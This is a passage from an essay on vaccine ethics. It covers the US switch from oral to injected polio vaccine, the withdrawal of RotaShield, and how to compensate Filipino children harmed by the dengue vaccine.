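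The history of polio vaccination shows how much easier the decision is when a safer alternative is available. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus and has saved millions of children from paralysis, but very rarely it paralyses a child who swallows it or someone in close contact. KQED reports that by 1996 it was paralysing eight or nine American children a year, though polio itself had not paralysed a child in the United States for over a decade. That year the United States decided to phase out the oral vaccine in favour of the injected one, which costs more but does not cause paralysis, and it stopped using the oral vaccine in 2000. Because the injected vaccine also protected against polio, the switch mainly cost money, and nobody had to weigh children paralysed against children saved.

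Many other countries kept the oral vaccine. Worldwide in 2017, wild polioviruses paralysed 22 children and viruses derived from the vaccine paralysed 96. Vaccination is the reason the first number is so low, so these figures are not evidence that it did more harm than good. They do show that the case for a vaccine can weaken as it succeeds, so a ministry should revisit its decision regularly.

Giving up a vaccine before its replacement exists can lead to deaths the vaccine would have prevented. The first rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, left the American market in 1999 because it caused one or two extra bowel blockages per 10,000 babies. In the nearly six years before a safer vaccine arrived, rotavirus killed more than half a million children a year, mostly in poor countries. RotaShield would have reached only some of them, but the epidemiologist Arthur Reingold told KQED that poor countries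 would almost certainly have been better off using it.

### Compensation

Children harmed by a justified vaccination programme may still be owed something. Endörfer describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm when debris falls from an aeroplane. People like him, who live under flight paths but never fly, each have a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. If justice depends only on the risks people face beforehand, Jeb is owed compensation only for that risk and not for the lost arm. Endörfer considers this callous, and argues that a theory based on what finally happens to people can allow air travel provided its victims are properly compensated.

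The same reasoning would treat the Filipino children even more harshly. As far as anyone knew, the vaccine improved each child's chances, so a strict ex ante view gives a child it harmed no claim. But the state chose the vaccine, and this child became ill while others benefited. That seems reason enough to pay for the child's treatment and any lasting damage, whether or not the decision was right.

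Deciding whom to pay is harder. By Flasche and colleagues' estimates, the vaccine caused only 28% of the severe cases among vaccinated children, so a court that required proof that the vaccine was the probable cause would reject a typical family's claim. Among children who had never had dengue before vaccination, the share rises to 57%, and the same court would compensate every family that could prove its child was in this group. But the blood test that might prove this after vaccination is often wrong.

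A fund could avoid this by helping every vaccinated child who develops severe dengue. It would pay for three or four children for each one the vaccine had harmed, and no family would have to prove the cause. Halstead and colleagues' programme of surveillance and better care would provide much the same help as care instead of money. The Philippine government instead asked Sanofi to refund the cost of the vaccination programme, about €60 million according to Thiongane. That money would have gone to the government and not necessarily to the children.
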